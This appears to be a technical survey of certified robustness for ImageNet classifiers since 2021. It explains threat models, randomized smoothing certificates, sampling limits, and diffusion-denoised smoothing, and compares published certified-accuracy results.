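# Certified robustness on ImageNet since 2021: diffusion-denoised smoothing and Lipschitz networks

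## What a robustness certificate promises and how small the radii are

Image classification means assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers usually test it at scale on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing gets 0.1% of them right, and strong neural networks get close to 90%. These networks have a weakness that Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups reported independently in 2013: an attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that it looks the same. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation.

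Many new defences have withstood the known attacks and then failed against a stronger or better-tuned one, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A robustness certificate is a way out of this cycle because it is a proof, for one classifier and one image, that no perturbation below a stated size changes the classifier's answer.

Since 2021, two kinds of method have raised the share of ImageNet photographs for which robustness can be proved, though the proofs still cover only very small perturbations. One adds noise to many copies of an image, cleans them with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. The other builds a network with a known limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input.

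### Measuring a perturbation

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. This is the threat model: the set of perturbations that a defence has to withstand. In the most common threat models the attacker knows the network completely and may add any perturbation δ whose size is at most some number ε. Size here means a norm, and two norms dominate the literature. For an image made up of d numbers,

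ℓ2 norm of δ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

ℓ∞ norm of δ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

The ℓ2 norm limits the total size of the change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over the whole image. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, so all of them can change at once. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and image files store them as grey levels from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255.

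The choice of ε depends on a judgement about how much a picture can change before people would say it shows something else. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, uses thresholds from earlier work that are small enough to keep a picture's true class the same. If ε were large enough to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, it would be correct for a classifier to change its answer.

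### What the proof covers

The simplest certificate is for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes a score w·x + b from the image x and predicts the class from the score's sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whose magnitude is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ in the ℓ2 norm. The sign therefore cannot change if ‖δ‖ is smaller than |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which is the distance from the image to the boundary between the classes. This distance is called a certified radius because the prediction provably stays the same under any smaller perturbation.

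Deep networks have no such formula. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides the methods for certifying them into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given radius, but as of 2019 nobody had scaled one beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), which is too small for ImageNet. A conservative method either proves that no harmful perturbation exists within the radius or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the prediction is robust. ImageNet certificates are conservative, so the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the actual distance may be much larger.

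The proof establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a wolf for a husky can still receive a valid certificate, which then guarantees, as Brau and colleagues point out, that it will make the same mistake for every image within the certified radius. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

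Stability is still useful to someone who receives a picture of unknown origin. If the certified radius at that picture is 0.5, every picture within that distance gets the same label. If an attacker made the picture by perturbing an original by less than 0.5, the original also gets that label, so the tampering did not change it. The recipient does not learn whether the label is correct or whether the attacker stayed within the limit.

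Robustness is also different from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no known way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its radii are tiny if its boundary runs close to most images.

### Accuracy with a proof and accuracy under attack

Researchers evaluate a classifier as a whole by measuring its accuracy on a labeled test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large, so a wrong prediction doesn't count even if it is certified as stable. Some papers abbreviate this as CRA or VRA. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attacks tried. The standard choice is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images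 that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones.

What one would really like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so in practice researchers can only enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

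The first inequality holds because an image with a valid proof has no adversarial example within the radius, but the certifier may fail to prove this for other robust images. The second holds because an image that an attack has broken is not robust, but the attack may miss perturbations that would break other images.

For example, one of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Those figures alone place its true robust accuracy at that radius between 49% and 67%. The classifier labels another 18% of images correctly, but without a proof of robustness at that radius. A successful attack on some of those images would lower the upper bound, and a sharper proof would raise the lower bound. The bounds are valid only if all the figures refer to the same classifier, norm and radius.

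For the classifier in this example, the lower end has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which runs an ordinary network on copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and takes the majority vote. Because the method estimates the vote from random samples, a certificate can be false, a risk that deterministic certificates do not have. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) puts the rate of false certificates at around 0.1%.

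### The radii in grey levels

The usual ImageNet input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount t, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is t × √150,528, or about 388t. Dividing a radius by 388 therefore gives the change per value for an evenly spread perturbation, and multiplying by 255 converts that change to grey levels. The other columns of the table use the same formula.

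| ℓ2 radius | Even change to every value | Values that can each move by one level | Largest change to a single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 0.09 levels | about 1,300 (0.9%) | 36 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.33 levels | about 16,000 (11%) | 127 levels |
| 1 | 0.66 levels | about 65,000 (43%) | 255 levels, the whole range |
| 3 | 1.97 levels | all | the whole range, for nine values at once |
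| 6.1 | 4 levels | all | the whole range, for 37 values at once |

At a radius of 0.5, which ImageNet papers quote most often, a change spread evenly over all pixel values is a third of one grey level. Levine and Feizi (2021) observe in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* that ordinary image files hold only whole levels, so an attacker could not save this change in one. The attacker could instead change about one value in nine by a single level. At a radius of 3, near the largest that researchers report, the even change is about two levels.

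A perturbation looks less negligible when it is concentrated in a few colour values. A radius of 1 is enough to move one colour value of one pixel across its whole range, ten values by 80 levels each, or a thousand by 8. Turning a black pixel white requires a radius of √3, about 1.7, because all three of its colour values move across their whole range.

These budgets are small, but attacks within them can defeat ordinary classifiers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that such classifiers' accuracy under attack is often close to zero at a budget of 0.5. A proof at that radius therefore rules out attacks that work on undefended networks.

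A radius means little without the image size and the pixel scale. CIFAR-10, a popular test set, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by 2.3 grey levels, seven times as much as on ImageNet. The diffusion models of Carlini and colleagues take pixel values from −1 to 1, so a certified radius on that scale has to be halved to compare it with radii on the scale from 0 to 1.

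Benchmarks of attacks on ImageNet mostly use the ℓ∞ norm. RobustBench allows an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255, or up to four grey levels on every value at once. The corners of that set lie at an ℓ2 distance of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1, from the original image, so an ℓ2 certificate would need that radius to cover the whole set. This is about twelve times the common radius of 0.5 and twice the ambitious radius of 3. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 by itself covers only ℓ∞ perturbations of up to a third of a grey level. But it also covers changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, such as moving a single value by 127 levels. Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 4/255 therefore refer to different threat models, and the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

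### Where certification stood in 2021

In March 2021, Levine and Feizi judged randomized smoothing to be the only certification technique that scaled to ImageNet. The base classifier, the network whose predictions on noisy copies of an image are put to a vote, has to recognise objects through heavy noise, and the best results came from networks trained specially for this. Two such methods reached a certified accuracy of 57% at radius 0.5. *MACER* (Zhai and colleagues, 2020) trained the network to enlarge the certified radius directly. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) averaged the outputs of several networks, so that predictions varied less from one noisy copy to the next.

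The alternative was to leave an existing classifier unchanged and remove noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) took an off-the-shelf ImageNet network that had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5 when smoothed directly. Adding a denoiser trained for the purpose raised this to 33%, or to 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's internals. In 2021 Lee made a first attempt at using a diffusion model as the denoiser and got 41%, still well below the specially trained networks.

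Carlini and colleagues collected the published figures. Certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was as follows:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| *MACER* | 57 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 57 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Salman and colleagues (custom denoiser) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Lee (diffusion denoiser) | 41 | 24 | 11 | – | – |

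Each row combines results from more than one classifier, because each figure is the best over several noise levels. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). The ensemble of Horváth and colleagues that certified 57% at radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 65.6%, while the one that certified 21.2% at radius 3 had 38.6%.

All of these certificates are probabilistic. Levine and Feizi had a deterministic certificate on ImageNet, but for a third norm, ℓ1, which sums the absolute changes. In 2021 there was no fast deterministic certificate on ImageNet for the ℓ2 norm. Hu and colleagues reported the first in 2023, at a radius of 36/255, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per value when spread evenly over the image.

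### What the 2021 problem list asked for

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues published in September 2021, included one sentence on certification. The first of its four areas was robustness, meaning that systems should withstand both rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. On attacks, it mainly called for broader definitions. Most research dealt with perturbations that were small in some norm, and the paper advised researchers to "avoid focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification".

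Hendrycks and colleagues wanted work on perceptible attacks and on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand. In one of their examples, malware does not need to resemble a harmless program closely, because the attack succeeds if the detector misses it. In another, someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it or distort it in a way no one has thought of. They also suggested studying attackers who can only query a system, and defences that compare several cameras or adapt while in use. The paper lists better certificates towards the end, along with larger training sets, new architectures and improved training losses.

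An appendix in the June 2022 revision rates adversarial robustness as the least neglected problem on its list, because it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and predicts steady progress. The exception is robustness to unforeseen attacks, which the appendix describes as fairly neglected.

By that standard, raising certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is progress on the part of the problem that many researchers already work on. There is still a case for working on it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard resistance to small perturbations as necessary for robustness, though not sufficient, and judge the problem largely unsolved after a decade. But it is defined precisely enough for researchers to measure their progress, and if they cannot make progress on it, Rando and colleagues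 see little hope for the less precisely defined problems of securing language models.

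## Certifying a prediction by voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier's stability follows from a theorem about Gaussian noise that requires only the original network's outputs, so the method works for networks of any size and design.

### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f, which can be any image classifier, casts one vote for each noisy copy x + ε of an image x. The Gaussian noise ε is independent for every pixel value and has standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that would win if the number of votes were unlimited:

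g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The certificate depends on pA and pB, the shares of the vote that the winning class and the runner-up would receive over an unlimited number of noisy copies. The noise level σ is the same for every image.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it certifies against. ImageNet experiments usually use noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Even at 0.25, a typical pixel value moves by about 64 grey levels, and the noise as a whole has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, almost 200 times the common certified radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change drowns out the attacker's small one.

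A network that has only seen clean photographs recognises objects poorly through this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

### Why the vote is stable

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ(z) is the share of the distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse and turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ(2) is 97.7%, so Φ⁻¹(97.7%) is 2. The runner-up's share cannot exceed 1 − pA, and putting that value in place of pB gives a simpler formula, which most papers use:

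R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a short proof that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most r/σ when the image moves a distance r. The transformed share therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. The raw share can change quickly near 50% but only slowly near 0% or 100%, and Φ⁻¹ evens out this difference.

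A perturbation of size r lowers the winner's transformed score by at most r/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r/σ. The prediction therefore cannot change while r is below the radius R, which is σ times half the original gap. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the same 1/σ bound to a network's internal features instead of its labels.

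Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem differently, by finding which base classifier, among all those with the same pA at x, would lose the most votes if the image moved in a given direction. This is a linear classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. If the image lies at a distance D from that boundary, the share of noisy copies on the image's side is Φ(D/σ), so the formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives exactly D.

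A flat boundary at distance R is consistent with the observed votes, so R is the largest radius anyone can prove from pA and pB alone. Earlier guarantees for the same kind of noise gave smaller radii. A real network's boundary is not flat, so the smoothed classifier may still be robust beyond R.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simpler formula certifies nothing if pA is at most one half, while the formula with both classes can still certify a radius. With pA = 45% and pB = 10%, for example, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ. Such split votes are more likely at high noise levels, where the base classifier's predictions are spread over many classes.

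### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from a finite number of votes. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw N new noisy copies and count the votes for that class. Cohen and colleagues used N = 100,000.
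3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on pA from this count, with a small error rate α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new copies because a class that leads in a small sample may lead partly by chance, and counting those votes again would bias the estimate upwards. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the guessed class will usually fail to win half of the new votes and the procedure will abstain.

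The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which excludes every value of pA so low that a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of at most α. If the implementation is correct, the procedure then has a probability of at most α of returning a radius for which the theorem's guarantee does not hold. According to *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), the same noise samples can be reused for every image. Each certificate remains valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent.

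A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires Φ⁻¹(pA) = 2, so about 97.7% of all possible noisy copies must get the winning label. Because of the confidence bound, the observed share must be slightly higher, about 9,820 votes out of 10,000. The table shows the radii for other vote counts with the same settings.

| Votes for the guessed class, out of 10,000 | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
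|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | below 50% | none (abstains) |
| 9,000 | 89.0% | 0.31 |
| 9,900 | 98.7% | 0.55 |
| 9,990 | 99.76% | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |

Even if the correct class gets 90% of the votes, the image does not count towards certified accuracy at radius 0.5. High certified accuracy requires a base classifier that is almost always right on noisy copies of the same image.

### Predicting without certifying

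Predicting a label takes less computation if no certified radius is needed. The procedure draws a small number of noisy copies, finds the two classes with the most votes, and tests whether the gap between their vote counts could be due to chance. If the gap is statistically significant, the procedure returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

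On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an image with 100,000 copies, but only 0.15 seconds to predict its label with 100. The quick predictions at σ = 0.25 were correct for 65% of test images. With 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000.

An attacker can exploit the option to abstain. A perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius cannot change the winner of the unlimited vote, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the prediction procedure often abstains. The certificate therefore protects the user from getting a different label, but not from getting no label. Cohen and colleagues note that one could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

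At 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet test set would take about 1,500 hours on one card, so researchers report certified accuracy on a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 500 images. Carlini and colleagues, whose base classifier includes a large diffusion model, used 1,000 images and reduced N to 10,000.

### The cap set by the number of samples

The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose that all N votes go to the same class. The true pA could still be slightly below 1, and the tightest lower bound is α^(1/N), the value at which a unanimous vote has probability α. The largest radius that the procedure can return is therefore

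R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

With N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 99.93% and the cap is 3.2σ. The cap would be the same for a classifier that gave one answer for every possible image, whose true radius is infinite. It rises very slowly with N:

| Samples N | Cap in units of σ | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
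| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raises the cap on the certified radius by less than the previous one did. Doubling the cap from 3.2σ to 6.4σ would take about 90 billion samples per image, so in practice much larger radii require more noise.

In published graphs, certified accuracy at a given noise level declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at this cap. The drop is abrupt because many images at the cap have unanimous or nearly unanimous votes and would get a larger radius with more samples.

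Results just below the cap also depend on N. Certifying a radius of 3σ, such as 1.5 at σ = 0.5, allows only 3 dissenting votes out of 10,000. With 100,000 samples it allows about 100, which is about three times the proportion. Carlini and colleagues' figures at radii 1.5 and 3 fall in this range, so part of their decline there may come from the smaller sample.

The cap also gives a quick way to check reported figures. A summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper attributes their certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 to the classifier with σ = 0.5, but with 100,000 samples that classifier cannot certify any radius above 1.91. The figure must belong to the classifier with σ = 1. Carlini and colleagues list it next to a clean accuracy of 44%, which matches that classifier.

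### Cutting the number of samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples and accept smaller radii. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured how much the radius shrinks for Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.73 with 10,000 samples, 0.60 with 1,000 and 0.33 with 100. Across the three noise levels, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 18% to 30%, and cutting them to 100 reduced it by a little over half.

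Seferis and colleagues also derived an approximate rule that the relative loss compared with unlimited sampling is proportional to 1/√N. At an error rate of 0.001, this gives a loss of about 51% with 100 samples, 16% with 1,000 and 5% with 10,000. By that rule, going from 10,000 samples to 1,000 should cause a loss of only about 12%, which is less than the loss measured on ImageNet.

Fixing the radius of interest in advance can reduce the number of samples further, because it is then enough to test whether pA is above the threshold for that radius. If the top class gets 60 of the first 100 votes, it is very unlikely to reach 97.7%, and drawing another 99,900 samples would be a waste. But one cannot check an ordinary confidence bound after every vote and stop when the result looks good, because each check is another chance of error.

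Horváth and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 55 by sampling in stages. They divided the permitted error rate equally among the stages and moved on to a larger sample only if the smaller one failed to certify the radius. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the stages with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every vote, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

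One of Voráček's constructions uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if pA equaled some value p. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler becomes that rich, the odds were probably not fair, and the procedure rules out that value of p. Running the game for every p at once leaves a shrinking range of plausible values, and sampling stops when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

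Voráček compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. The average number of samples needed to decide whether an image was robust at a given radius was as follows:

| Radius | Stages (Horváth and colleagues) | Betting (Voráček) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

These numbers are small next to the usual 100,000. Voráček also proved that confidence sequences can reach the best possible rate of convergence, so further work of this kind can improve on it only by a constant factor. The same paper introduces a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound that gives slightly larger radii for the same votes, mainly for images whose votes are nearly unanimous.

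The savings are smaller when the goal is to find the radius itself. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a small pilot sample to choose how many more samples to draw, so that the radius falls short of the full-budget result by no more than a set amount. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two adaptive methods that aim for an accurate radius. With a budget of 10,000 samples on CIFAR-10, they still used 5,883 and 7,281 on average.

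RRISE avoids sampling at prediction time by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the vote would turn out. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) had already proposed a learned substitute for the vote counts, but without a formal guarantee. Park and colleagues added a calibration step. They compare the surrogate's predictions with real votes on held-out images, find a margin at least as large as its overestimates on most of them, and subtract that margin from every later prediction.

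A single run of the surrogate then replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier. On four data sets, the share of images classified correctly with a positive certified radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from sampling. The hardest of the four was Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the figures were 27.4% and 28.0%. Producing the training data takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, compared with sampling that uses the full number of samples.

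The guarantee is much weaker than the usual one. The main comparison allows every method a 25% failure rate, instead of the standard 0.1%. The calibration also assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Park and colleagues mention this as a limitation when conditions change, but it matters more under attack, because an attacker deliberately chooses unusual images. The smoothing theorem protects the vote but not the surrogate, which is an ordinary network that imitates the vote.

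In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They approximate the network near the image with a linear function to work out how noise in the image would spread the class scores. They then sample from an approximate distribution of class probabilities, which takes much less computation than running the network. They report that certification takes almost ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

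Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for these certificates, but the certificates depend on how accurate the linear approximation is. The confidence bound accounts for the error from finite sampling, while the approximation is derived for small noise, and smoothing noise on ImageNet is not small. The higher certified accuracy they report over ordinary smoothing is also a reason for caution. With 100,000 real votes, the estimate of pA is already close to exact, and no valid method can prove a larger radius from pA alone. If the new method certifies much larger radii for the same network and noise, it is either overestimating pA or certifying a different classifier.

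## Putting a pretrained diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier

Ordinary classifiers make poor base classifiers because smoothing noise makes images unlike any in their training data. Salman and colleagues smoothed an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a convolutional network, without adapting it. It recognised only 12% of unperturbed images with enough noise to certify a radius of 0.5, and practically none with enough for a radius of 1.

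Training on noisy images fixes this, but it takes a separate training run for each noise level. A company that sells image recognition may not want to maintain a second, robust version of its model, and its customers cannot retrain the model.

### Cleaning each copy before the vote

In denoised smoothing, the denoiser and the unchanged classifier together serve as the base classifier:

f(x + ε) = classifier(denoiser(x + ε))

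The smoothing theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together just as it applies to a single network, so the certificate stays valid even if the denoiser is poor. A poor denoiser only causes more wrong votes, which shrink the certified radius.

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, and doesn't need to detect or undo the attacker's perturbation. Earlier defences tried to remove the perturbation itself, and stronger attacks broke them.

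For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues trained each denoiser in two stages, first to reproduce the original pixels and then to make the classifier give the cleaned image the same label as the original. The second stage left artifacts in the images but raised certified accuracy, since the vote depends only on the labels.

"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" certifies predictions of four commercial services (Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai) on 100 images. When a classifier's internals are unavailable, the second stage of training the denoiser uses other networks as stand-ins. The cost of queries limited the test to 100 noisy copies per image, which caps the certified radius at 0.38 for a noise level of 0.25.

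Each noise level needed its own denoiser, and training one for the ResNet-50 took about 51 hours on four graphics cards.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, and learns to do this by training on images with many different amounts of noise. Carlini and colleagues realised that anyone can download such a model and use it as a denoiser.

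The main difficulty is that diffusion models and randomized smoothing add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to the image x. A diffusion model also shrinks the image, so its training inputs have the form

x_t = √α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The timestep t indexes the amount of noise: as t rises, α_t falls from about 1 towards 0. Multiplying a smoothing copy by √α_t gives it the right amount of image, and its noise then has standard deviation √α_t × σ. This equals the √(1 − α_t) that the diffusion model expects if

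σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Convert the pixel values to the diffusion model's scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and add Gaussian noise.
2. Find the timestep t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ². This has to be done only once per noise level.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
4. Run the diffusion model once. It predicts the noise, and subtracting this prediction and undoing the scaling gives an estimate of the clean image.
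5. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier and count the label as one vote.
6. Repeat with fresh noise, 10,000 times on ImageNet, and calculate the certified radius from the votes as usual.

Carlini and colleagues fit the prediction procedure into fewer than 15 lines of code and note that it needs no new technical ideas.

Because the diffusion model's scale is twice as wide as the usual one, the noise level has to be doubled at the start and the certified radius halved at the end:

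| σ on the scale from 0 to 1 | σ on the scale from −1 to 1 | Matching α_t | Factor √α_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Carlini and colleagues' noise levels must refer to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.25 were on the scale from −1 to 1, 10,000 votes could certify a radius of at most 0.80 on that scale, or 0.40 after halving, but Carlini and colleagues report certificates at 0.5 for this noise level. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the conversion explicit by matching (1 − α_t)/α_t to (2σ)², so the radius is on the 0-to-1 scale without halving.

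### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs, and trained neither further. They tested 1,000 images at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table compares their certified accuracy, in percent, with earlier results, including those of an ensemble method from *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang and colleagues, 2021).

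| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Lee (diffusion denoiser, 2021) | 41.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Lead over the best earlier method | +14.1 | +9.7 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |

The gain at radius 0.5 is large, and clean accuracy also rose, from 65.6% for Horváth and colleagues' ensemble to 82.8%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Lee's earlier attempt did worse because diffusion models were not yet good enough.

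Carlini and colleagues claim the best results at every radius up to 2 and say they trail by 7 points at radius 3. But their own table shows Yang and colleagues' ensemble slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2, and more than 10 points ahead at 3. The differences at 1.5 and 2 are too small to matter, because with 1,000 test images each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

Using fewer noisy copies explains little of the deficit at radius 3. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images at that radius with 100,000 copies, and Zhang and colleagues still certified 10.4% with 10,000 copies and the same kind of network.

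In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same diffusion model and classifier and got higher figures: 74.0% at radius 0.5, 59.8% at 1, 47.0% at 1.5, 31.0% at 2 and 19.0% at 3. The choice of test images alone is unlikely to explain the gap of almost nine points at radius 1.5, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way. Comparisons with this method therefore depend on which results a paper uses.

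The image size also needs checking, because the certified radius applies to the image at the size at which it received the noise. Carlini and colleagues state their results for images of 224 by 224 pixels, but their published code, ethz-spylab's *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, uses a diffusion model for images of 256 by 256. Zhang and colleagues report that the BEiT classifier took images of 512 by 512. Enlarging an image after adding the noise does not affect the proof, because this step is part of the base classifier. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.33 grey levels at 224 by 224, but by 0.29 at 256 by 256.

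### The best noise level for each radius

Each figure in the top row of the table is the best of three noise levels. The full results, in percent, are:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros are a result of the cap that 10,000 copies put on the radius.

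Carlini and colleagues followed the usual convention of picking the best noise level for each radius, to make the comparison with earlier work fair. But users have to fix a deployed system's noise level before they know how strong an attack will be, so these results don't show what one system can do. A system that certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 certifies none at radius 1, while one that can certify radius 3 classifies only 60% of unperturbed images correctly and certifies 50% at radius 0.5, which is less than *MACER* achieved in 2020.

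The middle setting is a reasonable compromise. Its clean accuracy is 5.7 points lower than at σ = 0.25 and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 3.3 points lower, but it certifies more than half of the images at radius 1.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the best noise level on CIFAR-10 varies from image to image. But trying all three noise levels on each image and keeping the largest radius breaks the proof, because a perturbation within that radius could make the system switch to another level, where the vote may have a different winner.

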